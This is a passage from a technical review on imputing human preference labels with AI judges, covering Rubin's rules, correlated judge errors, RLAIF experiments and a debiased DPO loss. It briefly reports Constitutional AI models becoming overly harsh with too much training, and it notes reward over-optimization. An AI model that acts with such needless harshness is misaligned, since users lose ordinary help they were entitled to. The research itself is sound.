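The within-imputation variance is the ordinary sampling uncertainty, here 0.01. The between-imputation variance, here 0.0125, measures how much the answer depends on the imputed labels. The factor $1+1/M$ allows for the extra noise from using only five datasets. The pooled gap is 0.95, and its variance is $0.01 + 1.2 \times 0.0125 = 0.025$, so its standard error is 0.16. A developer with a single completed dataset would have reported a standard error of 0.10.

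For the interval, Bartlett and Hughes (2019), in *Bootstrap Inference for Multiple Imputation under Uncongeniality and Misspecification*, give the usual t distribution with

$$\nu = (M-1)\left(\frac{T}{(1+1/M)\,V_{\text{between}}}\right)^2$$

degrees of freedom. That is about 11 here, so the 95% interval extends 2.2 standard errors either side, from about 0.60 to 1.30.

Suppose the true gap is 0.45 and the judge's bias toward long answers raised all five estimates by 0.5. The interval then excludes the true value. The between-imputation variance depends on how far the five gaps lie from their average, so shifting them all equally doesn't change it. With 500 datasets and the same average and spread, the interval would narrow to about 0.66 to 1.24, and its lower end would be farther from the true value.

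### Proper imputation

Rubin's rules give valid intervals if the analysis would be valid with complete data and the imputation is proper. In practice, a proper imputation first draws plausible parameters for the imputation model, then draws the missing values from the model with those parameters.

Suppose people judged a random 100 of 1,000 comparisons between a new model and an old one, and preferred the new one in 70. A simple imputation fills each of the other 900 gaps with a random draw that favors the new model with probability 70%, treating that figure as known even though it is an estimate from only 100 answers. With many completed datasets, Rubin's rules then give a standard error of 2.0 percentage points. The standard error from the 100 answers is 4.6 points, so the nominal 95% interval contains the true share only about 61% of the time.

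A proper imputation would use a different probability for each dataset, perhaps 66% for one and 73% for another, to draw the 900 missing labels. If the probabilities vary with a standard deviation of 4.6 points, the pooled standard error is also 4.6 points. The imputed labels then correctly add no apparent precision, because the missing labels provided no new information.

Näf (2026), in *A Practical Guide to Modern Imputation*, warns that Rubin's rules tend to understate the variance for popular methods that draw the missing values but not the parameters. AI imputation has the same weakness. Of the methods that *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* compares, only a version of the mice software draws its parameters. It uses predictive mean matching, which fills a gap with an observed value from a similar case. The language models do not draw parameters, but in a check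 on two survey questions, bias explained their low coverage better than narrow intervals did.

An AI judge's parameters are its network weights, and they are the same in every completed dataset. Repeated labels from one judge therefore can't reflect uncertainty about whether that judge is a good model of people.

### When the imputation and the analysis do not match

The statistician Xiao-Li Meng introduced congeniality in 1994 to describe when an imputation and a later analysis are compatible. As Bartlett and Hughes explain it, the two are congenial if a single Bayesian model would produce the same imputations and, in large samples, the same estimates and variances as the analysis. If they are congenial, the imputation is proper for that analysis.

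An AI judge and a reward model are unlikely to be congenial. The judge reads the whole text and may choose $A$ over $B$, $B$ over $C$ and $C$ over $A$, while the reward model gives each response one score. Meng showed that without congeniality, Rubin's variance is sometimes too large, which makes intervals wider than necessary but safe. James Robins and Naisyin Wang showed in 2000 that it can also be too small.

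A mismatch can also bias the estimate. In *Misguided Use of Observed Covariates to Impute Missing Covariates in Conditional Prediction*, Manski, Gmeiner and Tambur (2021) showed that random imputations made without using the outcome of the later analysis shrink the imputed variable's estimated effect, even when data are missing at random. Their example was organ transplants, where one type of genetic mismatch between donor and recipient strongly predicts whether a graft survives. When they imputed that mismatch from other genetic data, its average estimated effect was close to zero.

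The same thing happens when a developer imputes preferences without using a feature of the reward. Suppose $A$ is the longer answer in half of the comparisons. People prefer it 70% of the time in that half and 50% of the time in the other, or 60% overall. They label a random tenth of the comparisons, and the developer fills in the rest with draws that favor $A$ 60% of the time regardless of length. In the completed data, people appear to prefer $A$ 61% of the time when it is longer and 59% when it isn't. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 2, and pooling more imputed datasets doesn't restore it.

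Robins and Wang proposed a variance formula that needs neither congeniality nor correct models. It requires calculations specific to each pair of imputation and analysis models, and Bartlett and Hughes knew of no software for it in 2019. It also assumes that the analyst fitted a parametric imputation model by maximum likelihood, so it does not apply to labels from a ready-made judge.

The bootstrap is easier to apply. The analyst draws rows from the original table with replacement, imputes the gaps in this new table, runs the analysis, and repeats the whole process many times. Bartlett and Hughes conclude that resampling before imputation generally gives valid intervals under uncongeniality, provided the estimate approaches the right value, whereas resampling the completed tables generally does not. The method takes a lot of computation, since common advice is to use at least 200 resamples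 for a variance and 1,000 for an interval based on percentiles. Bartlett and Hughes recommend a variant with many resamples but only two imputations in each, which would still require 400 reward models for 200 resamples.

The bootstrap can't correct biased estimates. In Näf's tests with 2,000 rows and a difficult missing-at-random pattern, bootstrap intervals had the intended 95% coverage for three methods that draw values at random. For a method that imputes a best guess, coverage was 45.5% because the estimates were too biased. Similarly, resampling the rows does not reveal a fixed AI judge's bias, because the judge gives much the same labels to the same comparisons in every resample.

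### Asking one judge several times

Developers have several ways to produce different labels or different rewards, but the spread that each produces has a different meaning:

| What the developer varies | What the spread reflects | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws from one judge | How undecided the judge is | The judge's training and instructions |
| The judge's instructions | Sensitivity to wording | The judge's training |
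| The judge | Differences between models | Errors that all the judges share |
| The reward model's random seed | Randomness in training | Every label |
| The reward model's sample of comparisons | The limited number of comparisons | The process that produced the labels |

In *LLMs as Implicit Imputers*, van Buuren tests whether repeated draws from one model meet a minimal requirement, which is that answers should vary more when the model has less information. He took 400 questions from SQuAD, a collection of factual questions with passages that contain the answers. GPT-4o mini, a small and now well outdated model, answered each question ten times at each of five levels of context, from the full passage to none. At the levels in between, it saw only the beginning of the passage.

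Van Buuren compared two measures of how much the ten answers varied. Confidence is the share that give the most common answer. Entropy is $-\sum_k p_k \log p_k$, where $p_k$ is the share that give answer $k$. It is zero when all ten agree and rises as they diverge. As he removed context, entropy rose as accuracy fell, but confidence fell too slowly. In a subset of 148 questions where the model needed the passage, accuracy dropped to 5% while confidence was still 52%. With half the passage, entropy explained 24% of the variation in accuracy across all 400 questions, compared with 19% for confidence. Entropy was about 80% lower with the full passage than with no passage.

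The table divides the questions by the model's answers with the full passage and without it:

| With the passage | Without the passage | Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | The same correct answer each time | 54 (13.5%) |
| Correct | The same wrong answer each time | 41 (10.2%) |
| Correct | Varying answers | 175 (43.8%) |
| Other patterns | | 130 (32.5%) |

The 41 consistently wrong cases matter most for imputation. One question was what "AFC" stands for in a passage about the Super Bowl. Without the passage, the model repeatedly answered Asian Football Confederation instead of American Football Conference. The entropy was zero, so nothing in the ten answers showed that information was missing. Van Buuren describes this as the behavior of an improper imputer. He suggests drawing answers from a pool of similar cases, as predictive mean matching does, but does not test this approach.

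Entropy's advantage over confidence does not extend to preference labels, because the two measures rank comparisons identically when there are only two possible answers. Van Buuren also doesn't apply Rubin's rules in full, since he has no within-imputation variance for a text answer. His result supports the narrower claim that a model's repeated answers often vary more when it lacks information but sometimes don't vary at all when it is wrong.

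Preference datasets make the problem worse because random variation in individual labels averages out. In the earlier example, people labeled 500 of the 10,000 comparisons. Suppose the judge labels the rest at random, with a 70% chance of $A$ each time. Combining many completed datasets with Rubin's rules gives an estimate of 69.5% with a standard error of 0.6 points. The interval runs from about 68% to 71%, far above the corrected estimates of 61% to 62%. Raising the judge's temperature, which makes its outputs more random, could change the interval's width without adding any information about what people prefer.

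Zhang and Martinez (2025), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, measured how little information repeated ratings add. Seven open models each judged ten times whether an answer agreed with a reference answer, under three sets of instructions. On a balanced set of 150 items, ten ratings carried as much information as 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. Across all their settings, an analyst who treated the ten as independent would typically get a standard error about 2.7 times too small. Zhang and Martinez estimate that on the balanced set, even an unlimited number of ratings would carry less information than two independent ones. These figures concern questions with right answers, but they arise because a judge repeats its mistakes on the same item, which also happens when it judges preferences.

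### Changing the instructions or the judge

Varying the instructions can reveal when a label depends on their wording. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) combines varied annotations into an ensemble to reduce this noise. It still recommends that experts annotate about 5% to 10% of the texts so the analyst can correct bias.

Different judges can make similar errors even though companies train their models separately. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested nine models from seven families on language questions, each answered by 100 people. The models' errors were so similar that their nine votes carried about as much information as 2.2 independent votes. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 of 1,000 questions, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such case. The effective number of votes stayed between 2.0 and 2.5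 across three datasets, three prompts and two temperatures. It was 2.0 on a test with pairs of responses.

Kohli's figure comes from the formula

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho},$$

where $n$ is the number of judges and $\rho$ the average correlation between their errors. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, applied it to preference pairs with reference labels. Their main panel used five small open models, each with two styles of instructions. The average correlation was 0.21, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5. On one dataset, judges with the same style of instructions were no more alike in their errors than judges with different styles.

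Stronger judges made fewer errors but shared more of them. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each agreed with 91% to 93% of the reference labels. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, and all three were wrong together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would be. By the same formula, the three were equivalent to 1.4 independent judges. Adding small open models to a panel of frontier models raised the effective number of judges, but the mixed panel's majority vote was less accurate on that dataset than that of the three frontier models alone (91.5% compared with 93.3%).

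Errors in the reference labels can make judges look more alike than they are. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove that noise in the standard of quality looks exactly like an error that every judge shares. When Hossain and colleagues checked for this by randomly flipping up to 10% of their reference labels, the correlation rose only from 0.208 to 0.226. The effect could be larger on comparisons where people split 70 to 30. To correct for it, Afrin and Shihab propose measuring the judges' errors against two standards whose own errors are independent. For preferences, these might be labels from two different people.

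Even perfectly measured disagreement between judges can't reveal an error they all share. Suppose three judges each score a long answer 8. The answer's quality may be 8, or it may be 6 and all three judges added 2 for length. Afrin and Shihab prove this in general. Adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so an analyst needs outside evidence or further assumptions to separate quality from shared error.

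But Rubin's rules do not require independent errors. In a proper imputation, the true value behaves like one more draw. Each draw's error is its difference from that same true value, so any two errors have a correlation of one half, ignoring ordinary sampling error. Afrin and Shihab's formula for the variance of a panel's average error gives the same figure. If every judge's reward gap has error variance $s^2$, the average of $M$ judges has error variance $s^2(\rho + (1-\rho)/M)$, while the between-imputation term in Rubin's rules averages $s^2(1-\rho)(1+1/M)$. The two are equal only when $\rho$ is 0.5. With three judges and a correlation of 0.9, the between-imputation term would average a seventh of the actual error variance.

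The correlation of 0.56 in Hossain and colleagues' test can't simply go into this formula, because it is between errors on single labels, and the formula uses the correlation between errors in a learned reward gap. Errors in the reward gap could be more strongly correlated if the judges share a preference for length, or less if each judge has its own bias. A developer would need human labels to measure that correlation.

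Some shared errors cancel in comparisons. *Wrong Together* (2026) studied language models that simulate users in different countries. The models shared 58% of their error variance, and 65% of that shared part was constant across countries. Disagreement between the models identified invalid estimates of differences between countries better than it identified invalid estimates for single countries. An error that is constant across countries cancels when one country's estimate is subtracted from another's. Similarly, a tendency to score every response too high by the same amount cancels in a reward gap, but a preference for longer responses does not cancel when one response is longer.

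### Training several reward models

Developers can also train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels. In an early study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used disagreement within an ensemble to choose comparisons for people to label, and found no significant improvement. On synthetic data, the disagreement was only weakly related to the model's error, even in the best case.

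To find the cause, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of a language model from scratch with different random seeds, then fine-tuned each copy five times as a reward model. The 25 reward models were almost equally accurate on familiar data. They disagreed more on responses from a policy trained against one of them, especially when the models came from different pretraining runs. Averaging their scores therefore helped, but it did not remove errors all 25 shared. Policies trained for summary quality wrote overly long summaries, and those trained for factual accuracy wrote overly short ones. Two of the three tasks used preference labels from people, so reward models can share errors even without an AI judge. Training them all on one AI judge's labels would add that judge's errors.

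Recent theory is consistent with those experiments. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble of reward models grows, the policy trained against it approaches the best achievable policy if the average reward is right. If the models share a bias, the trained policy instead approaches the one that is best for the biased average.

*RewardUQ* (2026) compared several measures of reward uncertainty on models with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters and found no method that was best everywhere. The size of the model and its starting point mattered more. One of the cheaper methods fits only a linear final layer and approximates the distribution of its weights $\theta$ by a normal distribution. For a comparison with feature difference $d$, the variance of the reward gap is then

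$$d^\top H^{-1} d, \qquad H = \lambda I + \sum_i d_i d_i^\top,$$

where $\lambda$ is a constant and the sum covers all the training comparisons. In this simplified form, $H$ depends on the features of the comparisons but not on the labels. Ten thousand AI labels therefore reduce the reported uncertainty exactly as much as 10,000 human labels on the same comparisons, whether or not the judge is right.

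Such a method can still supply the within-imputation variance, which is calculated as if the labels in a completed dataset were real. Liu and colleagues describe how to construct confidence intervals for reward gaps from logistic models of this kind. *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2025) reports simulations in which intervals for a learned reward contained the true value close to 95% of the time. Neither approach replaces the between-imputation variance, which has to come from different plausible human labels.

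### Drawing labels from a calibrated model

A developer can come closer to proper imputation by treating the AI label as a predictor of the missing human label. *Marformer* likewise holds that predictions of human ratings should be calibrated against human judgments because AI ratings may be biased. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) describes multiple imputation as a way to carry uncertainty about labels and raters into later estimates. For preference data, the procedure could work as follows:

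1. Take the comparisons that have both a human and an AI label. Fit a logistic regression that predicts the human label from the AI label, the features in the reward model and any variables that determined which comparisons people received.
2. Draw a set of coefficients from a normal distribution centered on the estimates, with their estimated covariance matrix.
3. With these coefficients, calculate the probability that a person prefers $A$ in each unlabeled comparison, and draw a label with that probability.
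4. Fit the reward model to the recorded and drawn labels together, then calculate the reward gaps and their variances for a fixed list of comparisons.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each completed dataset, and pool each reward gap with Rubin's rules.

The regression in step 1 includes the reward's features to avoid the shrinkage that Manski and colleagues found. Repeated sampling from a judge omits step 2. In the 10,000 comparisons, drawing labels with the AI label as the only predictor gives a pooled share of 61.2% for $A$ and a standard error of 1.8 points, the same as PPI++. If the developer skipped step 2, the standard error would fall to 0.6 points, and the 95% interval would contain the true share only about half the time.

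The two methods agree, so a developer who only wants this share gains nothing from multiple imputation. But each completed dataset contains ordinary labels, so a developer can train on it with any method and calculate many reward gaps from the same set of models. The intervals still depend on a reliable variance estimate from each fit, which is easier to get for a linear final layer than for a whole network.

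The developer pools reward gaps rather than scores because preference labels do not fix a reward model's zero point. Eisenstein and colleagues show that the zero point can even differ between prompts. Pooling network weights would be worse, since two networks can give identical scores even when their internal units are in a different order.

The procedure can correct the averages without correcting the individual labels. In Zhang and Martinez's experiment, people's labels for 10% of the items cut the average error in the estimated share of correct answers from 0.122 to 0.027 in settings where the judge was better than chance. The labels did not help the model identify which of the other items were correct. The improvement is somewhat overstated because the researchers used the true answers to balance the labeled sample.

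Twenty imputations require training 20 reward models, or 20 language models with DPO. Training only the final layer of each reward model takes little compute, but the pooled interval then leaves out any uncertainty about the features from the frozen layers.

Calibration also assumes that labels are missing at random, meaning that, given the variables in the regression, human and AI labels are related in the same way whether or not a person labeled the comparison. If no person labeled any comparisons about grief, the regression will extrapolate from other topics, and the interval will not reflect the risk that the relationship is different for grief.

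Voluntary feedback violates the assumption more directly. In the earlier example, 1,000 users each see a blunt and a flattering answer, and 50% prefer the blunt one. Calibrated draws give an estimate of 37%, with a 95% interval from about 33% to 41%.

The developer can turn this procedure into a sensitivity analysis by adding a constant to the log-odds in step 3. In this example, the right constant is $\log 6$, the log of the odds ratio of silence, but the developer cannot learn that ratio from the recorded data. *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* suggests that language models may be more useful for proposing such departures from missingness at random than for imputing missing values in a main analysis.

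## Experiments that replaced human labels with AI labels

A developer can train one model on human labels and another on AI labels, then ask people which model's answers they prefer. Researchers have run such experiments since 2022, and the models trained on AI labels have often done about as well. But testing the finished models shows only indirectly how closely the AI labels matched people's judgments.

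### Harmlessness labels from written principles

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic (December 2022) divided the labeling between people and a language model. People compared responses for helpfulness, and the model compared them for harmlessness. The researchers trained the reward model on 135,296 human labels and 182,831 AI labels.

For each harmlessness label, the judge saw a conversation, two responses and one of 16 written principles, drawn at random. One principle asked for the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers used the judge's probabilities for the two responses as soft labels, which worked much better than hard labels. They suspect this is because the probabilities were fairly well calibrated, at least on test comparisons that the team wrote itself.

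In another version, the judge reasoned step by step before choosing. Its reasoning usually favored one response clearly, so its probabilities were close to 0% or 100%. The researchers limited these probabilities to between 40% and 60%, because without a limit the trained model gave more extreme responses. A looser limit of 20% to 80% helped only slightly. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a label of 99% corresponds to a reward gap of 4.6, while a label of 60% corresponds to 0.41. The limit reduces overconfidence, but the resulting labels do not estimate how people would split, since even a unanimous preference would get a label of 60%.

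Crowdworkers judged the models trained on AI harmlessness labels to be more harmless than a model trained on human labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. With too much training, however, some models became overly harsh or told users "you are valid, valued, and cared for" in response to most hostile prompts.

The models differed in more than the source of their labels. The human harmlessness labels came from an earlier project whose instructions probably led workers to favor evasive answers. In the final test, crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers, so they judged by a somewhat different standard from the one behind the human labels. The models trained on AI labels also had an advantage from the start, because they had already learned from answers that a model had revised to be less harmful.

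Because of the lack of overlap described earlier, the experiment can't show how often the AI labels matched human judgments on harmlessness.

### Simulated annotators that disagree

In May 2023, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023), from Stanford, used AI labels to build a simulator in which researchers could try out training methods cheaply before paying for human labels. Training on the simulated labels therefore had to behave like training on human labels, including failing in the same ways.

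The team created 13 simulated annotators by varying the language model, the prompt format and the examples in the prompt. This pool agreed with the majority vote of three people 65% of the time, compared with 66% for another person. One GPT-4 prompt did better, at 68%, but labels from a single GPT-4 prompt varied much less than people's. Dubois and colleagues measured how often a new label from each source differed from the majority of three others from the same source:

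| Source of labels | Labels that differ from the majority |
|---|---|
| People | 35% |
| One GPT-4 prompt | 10% |
| Pool of 13 simulated annotators | 26% |
| The same pool, with 25% of labels flipped at random | 43% |

They used the last of these for training. With human labels, a model's answers improved at first as training raised their learned reward, then got worse, which is the over-optimization that Gao and colleagues had described. The same happened with the noisy pool, but with the single GPT-4 prompt the answers never got worse. With that prompt, choosing the best of 1,024 answers also looked much better than reinforcement learning, contrary to the results with human labels. Random label flips alone seemed enough to bring back the over-optimization, although it was strongest with both the flips and the 13 annotators.

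Labels with too little spread can therefore mislead a developer about how far to optimize. A likely cause is that the random flips make a reward model trained on only 10,000 comparisons less accurate. Flipping 25% of labels halves the signal in each one, so for close comparisons a developer needs about four times as many labels to estimate a reward gap equally well. A difference between AI and human tastes is unlikely to be the cause, because in both simulations the judges that graded the answers had much the same preferences as those that labeled the training data.

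The added noise imitated human disagreement only roughly. It flipped labels on clear comparisons as often as on close ones, and it left the labels more variable than people's. Proper imputation would vary the labels most where people disagree most.

Realistic noise also made the labels worse for training. People compared each trained model's answers with those of Davinci003, an older OpenAI model. The model trained on human labels won 55% of the time, the one trained on labels from the single GPT-4 prompt won 50%, and the one trained on the noisy pool won 43%, compared with 44% for the starting model. Van Buuren's simulation showed a similar conflict between accurate guesses and realistic variation.

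The simulator ranked 11 systems almost exactly as people did, with a rank correlation of 0.98, but its win rates were off by several percentage points in both directions, so they were unreliable measures of the size of a preference. The simulated annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to Davinci003's 61% of the time, while people did so 53% of the time. They preferred the starting model's answers to Davinci003's 37% of the time, compared with 44% for people.

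### Human and AI labels on the same comparisons

Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2024) at Google compared human and AI labels directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, first released in 2023. They trained small PaLM 2 models to summarize Reddit posts, give helpful replies and give harmless replies. For each task, they trained one reward model on human labels from a public dataset and another on soft labels from a large PaLM 2 model. They showed the large model each pair of responses in both orders and averaged its probabilities.

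| Human evaluation | Summaries | Helpful replies |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF preferred to the starting model | 71% | 63% |
| RLHF preferred to the starting model | 73% | 64% |
| RLAIF preferred to RLHF | 50% | 52% |

Neither head-to-head result differed significantly from 50%. For the third task, evaluators rated each reply separately and considered 88% of the RLAIF model's replies harmless, compared with 76% for the RLHF model and 64% for the starting model.

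Some of the gain in summaries came from length, since both trained models wrote longer ones. After adjusting for length, Lee and colleagues estimated that RLAIF beat the starting model 59% of the time and RLHF beat it 61% of the time. RLAIF won 47% of the direct comparisons with RLHF. An AI judge also helped choose which version of each model the evaluators saw, including the RLHF models, so the human-label condition also depended partly on AI judgments.

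With the best prompt for each task, the judge agreed with 78.0% of the human labels for summaries, 69.1% for helpfulness and 72.1% for harmlessness. These rates were a poor guide to the quality of the trained models. A much smaller judge agreed with only 62.7% of the human labels for summaries, but the model trained on its labels still beat the starting model 68% of the time, or 59% after the adjustment for length, the same as with the large judge. In another test, changing only the prompt raised agreement from 76.1% to 78.0%. This time people preferred the model trained with the higher-agreement prompt 59% of the time, even though its reward model matched fewer human labels (74.2% against 77.9%).

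One would expect this if the type of error matters more than the rate. The small judge chose the same position 56% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the two summaries. Averaging over both orders turns much of that error into weaker preferences instead of a lasting bias. The experiment did not separate the two types of error, so this explanation is a guess.

A model trained on both human and AI labels for summaries did no better than one trained on human labels alone. It beat the starting model 71% of the time, compared with 74% for human labels alone, a difference that was not statistically significant. Averaging the AI judge's probabilities over 16 randomly sampled explanations lowered its agreement with people from 78.0% to as low as 72.8%.

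A win over the starting model may also reflect how weak that model was. *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) found that training on example answers from a stronger model matched or beat RLAIF. Some of the improvement attributed to AI preference labels could therefore come from the judge being more capable than the model that wrote the original examples.

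### What the confidence filter does to the agreement rate

Lee and colleagues compare the judge's 78% agreement on summaries with an estimated 73% to 77% agreement between people, and conclude that the judge does well in absolute terms. But they measured the judge only on summary comparisons where the annotator was highly confident, with a rating of 1, 2, 8 or 9. They did not apply this filter to the other two tasks.

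The human figures come from *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020). That paper ignored confidence when it measured agreement and excluded only comparisons that someone considered a tie, so the judge had an easier test than the people did.

Suppose people split 90 to 10 on half of the comparisons and 60 to 40 on the other half, and annotators are confident only about the first half. Two people agree 82% of the time on the clear comparisons and 52% on the close ones, or 67% overall. An AI judge that behaves exactly like another person also agrees with people 67% of the time. If a researcher tests it only on the clear comparisons, its agreement rises to 82%, and it seems to beat the overall human rate by 15 points.

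Lee and colleagues' judge could thus agree with human labels well under 78% of the time on all summaries. A fair human benchmark for the filtered comparisons would probably be above 77%, since the researchers in the 2020 study agreed with each other about 65% of the time on the hardest type of pair and 80% on the easiest. The filter did not affect the win rates, because the reward models were trained on the full dataset.

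Using the same filter on training data would discard useful labels. The 2020 study found that low-confidence labels were less useful than high-confidence ones but still better to include than to leave out. *The Impact of Preference Agreement in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) similarly warns that selecting for high agreement can leave comparisons from which a model learns only superficial lessons.

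### Equal win rates and uneven errors

Two models can have a head-to-head win rate of 50% even if each is better on some prompts. If the RLAIF model wins 70% of the time on factual posts and 30% on emotional ones, with equal numbers of each, it wins 50% overall. The AI labels would then have led to opposite errors on the two types of post.

Lee and colleagues saw possible signs of such differences when they read the summaries. The RLHF model sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, where the RLAIF model did not, but the RLAIF model sometimes wrote less fluently. A blind ranking of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but that could easily be too few to detect one.

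Researchers at Tencent checked their judge separately on different types of prompt. Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *HRLAIF*, had GPT-3.5 label responses to 18,500 Chinese and English prompts, then asked people to check 500 pairs from each main category. They also tried a hybrid method for mathematics and multiple-choice questions, in which the judge first checked each response against a known answer:

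| Type of prompt | Accuracy of the basic AI labels | Accuracy with known answers |
|---|---|---|
| Open questions | 78% | 78% (same method) |
| Reasoning, reading comprehension and summaries | 57% | 57% (same method) |
| Mathematics | 56% | 80% |
| Multiple choice | 48% | 82% |
| All | 59% | 68% |

On multiple-choice questions, the basic labels were no better than chance. The judge tended to favor detailed, well-presented responses even when they were wrong.

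People preferred the model trained on the basic labels to the starting model, with a win ratio of 58%, but the share of answers they found satisfactory fell from 63% to 58%. Many answers that were already satisfactory became longer or better organized and so won their comparisons, while other answers gained mistakes. The average score on four standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and coding also fell, from 47.3 to 39.4.

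With the hybrid labels, the win ratio was 57% and the satisfactory share rose to 65%. These percentages come from only 240 test prompts, 20 in each of 12 categories, so one answer changes a category's result by 5 percentage points. The losses did not closely follow label accuracy. The satisfactory share for mathematics stayed at 25% under both methods, while the share for classification fell from 80% to 65% with the basic labels.

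### Prompted judges and trained reward models

A developer with some preference labels can also train a model to predict the rest, as in ordinary imputation. *Generative Reward Models* (Mahan, Phung and colleagues, 2024) compared this approach with prompting an off-the-shelf model to act as a judge, using Llama 3.1 8B throughout.

The prompted judge matched 68% of the labels on new comparisons from UltraFeedback, a dataset of general instructions, while most of the models trained on that dataset matched about 73% to 74%. The difference was larger on UltraInteract, which covers mathematics, code and logic. The prompted judge matched 69% of the labels there, while conventional reward models matched about 94%.

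The advantage disappeared when the reward models trained on UltraInteract were tested on RewardBench, a separate benchmark. On its reasoning questions, the Bradley-Terry reward model did worse than random guessing, while the prompted judge got 77% right. A third type of model did best on these questions, with 87%. Mahan and colleagues had trained it to write out its reasoning before choosing, rewarding explanations that led to the recorded label. On the other RewardBench questions, it scored 75%, slightly below the prompted judge's 78%.

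This suggests that, for imputation, a model fitted to the available labels is the better choice for comparisons similar to the labeled ones, but it can fail badly on other topics. A prompted judge's performance drops less when the topic changes because the judge never depended on those labels. The UltraFeedback results are weaker evidence about human preferences because the dataset's labels are AI feedback, so the results show how well one model can predict another's choices.

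### Agreement and bias in current judges

Judges have become much more accurate since these experiments, but their errors are still unevenly distributed. *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?* (2026) tested whether recent models could tell correct answers from incorrect ones. Most were 94% to 98% accurate overall. GPT-5.5 made 53 errors in its default setting, and 52 of them were in one subset of the benchmark, where it was 63% accurate.

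Two judges with the same accuracy can also err in different directions. In that test, Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Terra were both about 96% accurate, but 82% of Sonnet's wrong verdicts were too lenient, compared with 44% of Terra's. The judges graded correctness, which is easier to score than preference because each answer has a right verdict.

An AI judge's agreement with people is harder to interpret when people have no clear preference. *Judging the Judges* (2026) reports that its best judge, Gemini 2.5 Flash, reached 71.0% agreement on MT-Bench, a common test of chatbot answers. In the same study, two annotators compared 30 pairs of answers with the same content, one in plain prose and one with headings and lists. They chose the formatted version 57% of the time and agreed with each other on only 53% of the pairs. For this reason, *PromptOps* (2026) recommends interpreting a judge's agreement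 relative to agreement among people. It also notes that choosing a more capable judge does not eliminate biases toward position, length or a model's own family.

A more demanding test uses responses that differ in only one respect. *LLMAdBench* (Ai, Liu et al., 2026) placed the same advertisement at four different points in the same answer and collected 18,576 human judgments of the resulting pairs. It then tested eight AI judges, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Even the most stable judges changed about a quarter of their verdicts when the two versions switched order.

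Some instability is understandable when the versions are so similar, but the judges also preferred different placements for the advertisement than people did. Disagreement among people does not explain this difference, because random halves of the human data gave nearly identical average preferences (reliability of about 0.97). An 8-billion-parameter model that Ai and colleagues trained on some of the human judgments predicted the rest better than any of the eight judges did.

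Measuring bias toward length also requires comparing AI judges with people. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) found this bias in three of four judges and warns that overall accuracy against human preferences can hide such differences. But an apparent preference for length may be a preference for something that accompanies it. In *DSArena* (2026), 779 people cast 2,038 votes between data analyses by AI agents, and the report with more words won 68% of the time. After the researchers accounted for which agents were competing and for eight other features, word count was no longer clearly associated with winning, but extra figures and tables still were.

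A judge that rewarded only word count would therefore often agree with these voters, but training a model on its labels could produce longer reports without the figures and tables that people liked. The study looks for such differences by having three current judges vote on 500 of the same pairs and comparing their choices with people's on each of the nine features. This comparison comes close to measuring the bias that a reward model would learn from the judges' labels.

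Developers can run this check only where they have human labels, and many evaluations have none for the comparisons that an AI judge labeled. Some evaluations use another model's verdicts as the reference instead. *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification* (2026) compared judges with the verdicts of GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. The judges ranked in nearly the same order under both references, with a correlation of 0.99. The rankings are therefore unlikely to mainly reflect a model's preference for its own family, but a high correlation can't rule out errors that both references share.

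## Experiments that corrected AI labels during training

A developer with a small sample of human labels can put the correction from prediction-powered inference into the training loss, so that each update to the model accounts for the judge's measured errors. Several papers from 2026 test this method or examine which comparisons people should label. They differ on whether the correction should remove all of the judge's bias or leave some of it to reduce noise.

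### Subtracting the judge's error from the DPO loss

Xia and colleagues call their method debiased direct preference optimization (DB-DPO), or DDPO in the first version of the paper. The judge labels every comparison, including the ones people labeled. With $n$ human-labeled comparisons, $m$ others, and $\ell$ for the DPO loss of a language model $\pi$, the corrected loss is

$$L(\pi) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{R_i=0} \ell(\pi;\hat Z_i) \;-\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{R_i=1} w_i\big[\ell(\pi;\hat Z_i) - \ell(\pi; Z_i)\big].$$

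Let $h_i$ be the reward gap between $A$ and $B$ that the language model currently implies. The bracket then equals $(Z_i - \hat Z_i)\,h_i$, so comparisons on which the judge and the person agree contribute nothing to the correction. When the judge picked $A$ and the person picked $B$, the correction adds $w_i h_i/n$ to the loss, and training pushes the gap toward $B$.

The weight $w_i$ matters when different models wrote the AI-labeled and human-labeled responses, as happens when a developer takes human labels from an old public dataset. It is the probability of a pair of responses under the model that wrote the AI-labeled pairs, divided by its probability under the model that wrote the human-labeled pairs. If each response in a pair is 1.5 times as likely under the first model, the weight is 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. Xia and colleagues estimate the weights with a classifier trained to distinguish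 the two sets.

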